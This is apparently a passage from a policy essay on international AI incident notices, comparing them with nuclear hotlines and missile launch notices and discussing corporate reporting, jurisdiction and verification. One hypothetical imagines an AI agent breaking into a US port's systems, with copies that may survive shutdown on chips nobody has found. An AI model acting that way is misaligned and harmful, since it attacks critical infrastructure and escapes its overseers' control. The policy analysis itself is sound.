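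AI incident notices could also use a fixed format, as missile launch notices do, but they would need fields for doubts and corrections. A launch notice gives a planned date and place, while an AI notice describes an event that the sender did not plan and may not yet understand.

The biggest practical difference from the nuclear hotlines is that an AI incident warning would start with a private company. Governments own nuclear weapons and can order their officers to report an accident. An AI developer employs the people who understand an incident, controls the system that caused it, and has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not by itself oblige companies to report incidents, so each country would also need domestic law.

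It may also be unclear which government should send the notice. Suppose a Brazilian company runs a Chinese model as an agent on rented computers in Ireland, and the agent breaks into an American port's computer systems. Four countries are connected to the incident, and perhaps none would have all the facts. The United States and China could each agree to report any serious incident involving a developer, operator or data centre on its territory, even if this sometimes produced two notices about the same event.

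A government that receives a missile launch notice can check it against radar, but an AI agent starts work without any signal visible from abroad. The receiving government can check whether an intrusion on its own network has stopped, but not whether the company has shut down every copy of the agent. Some tools designed to verify AI agreements could help. If chips kept signed records that both governments trusted, the sender could prove that the chips it had identified were no longer running the agent. The records would not cover copies on chips that nobody had found.
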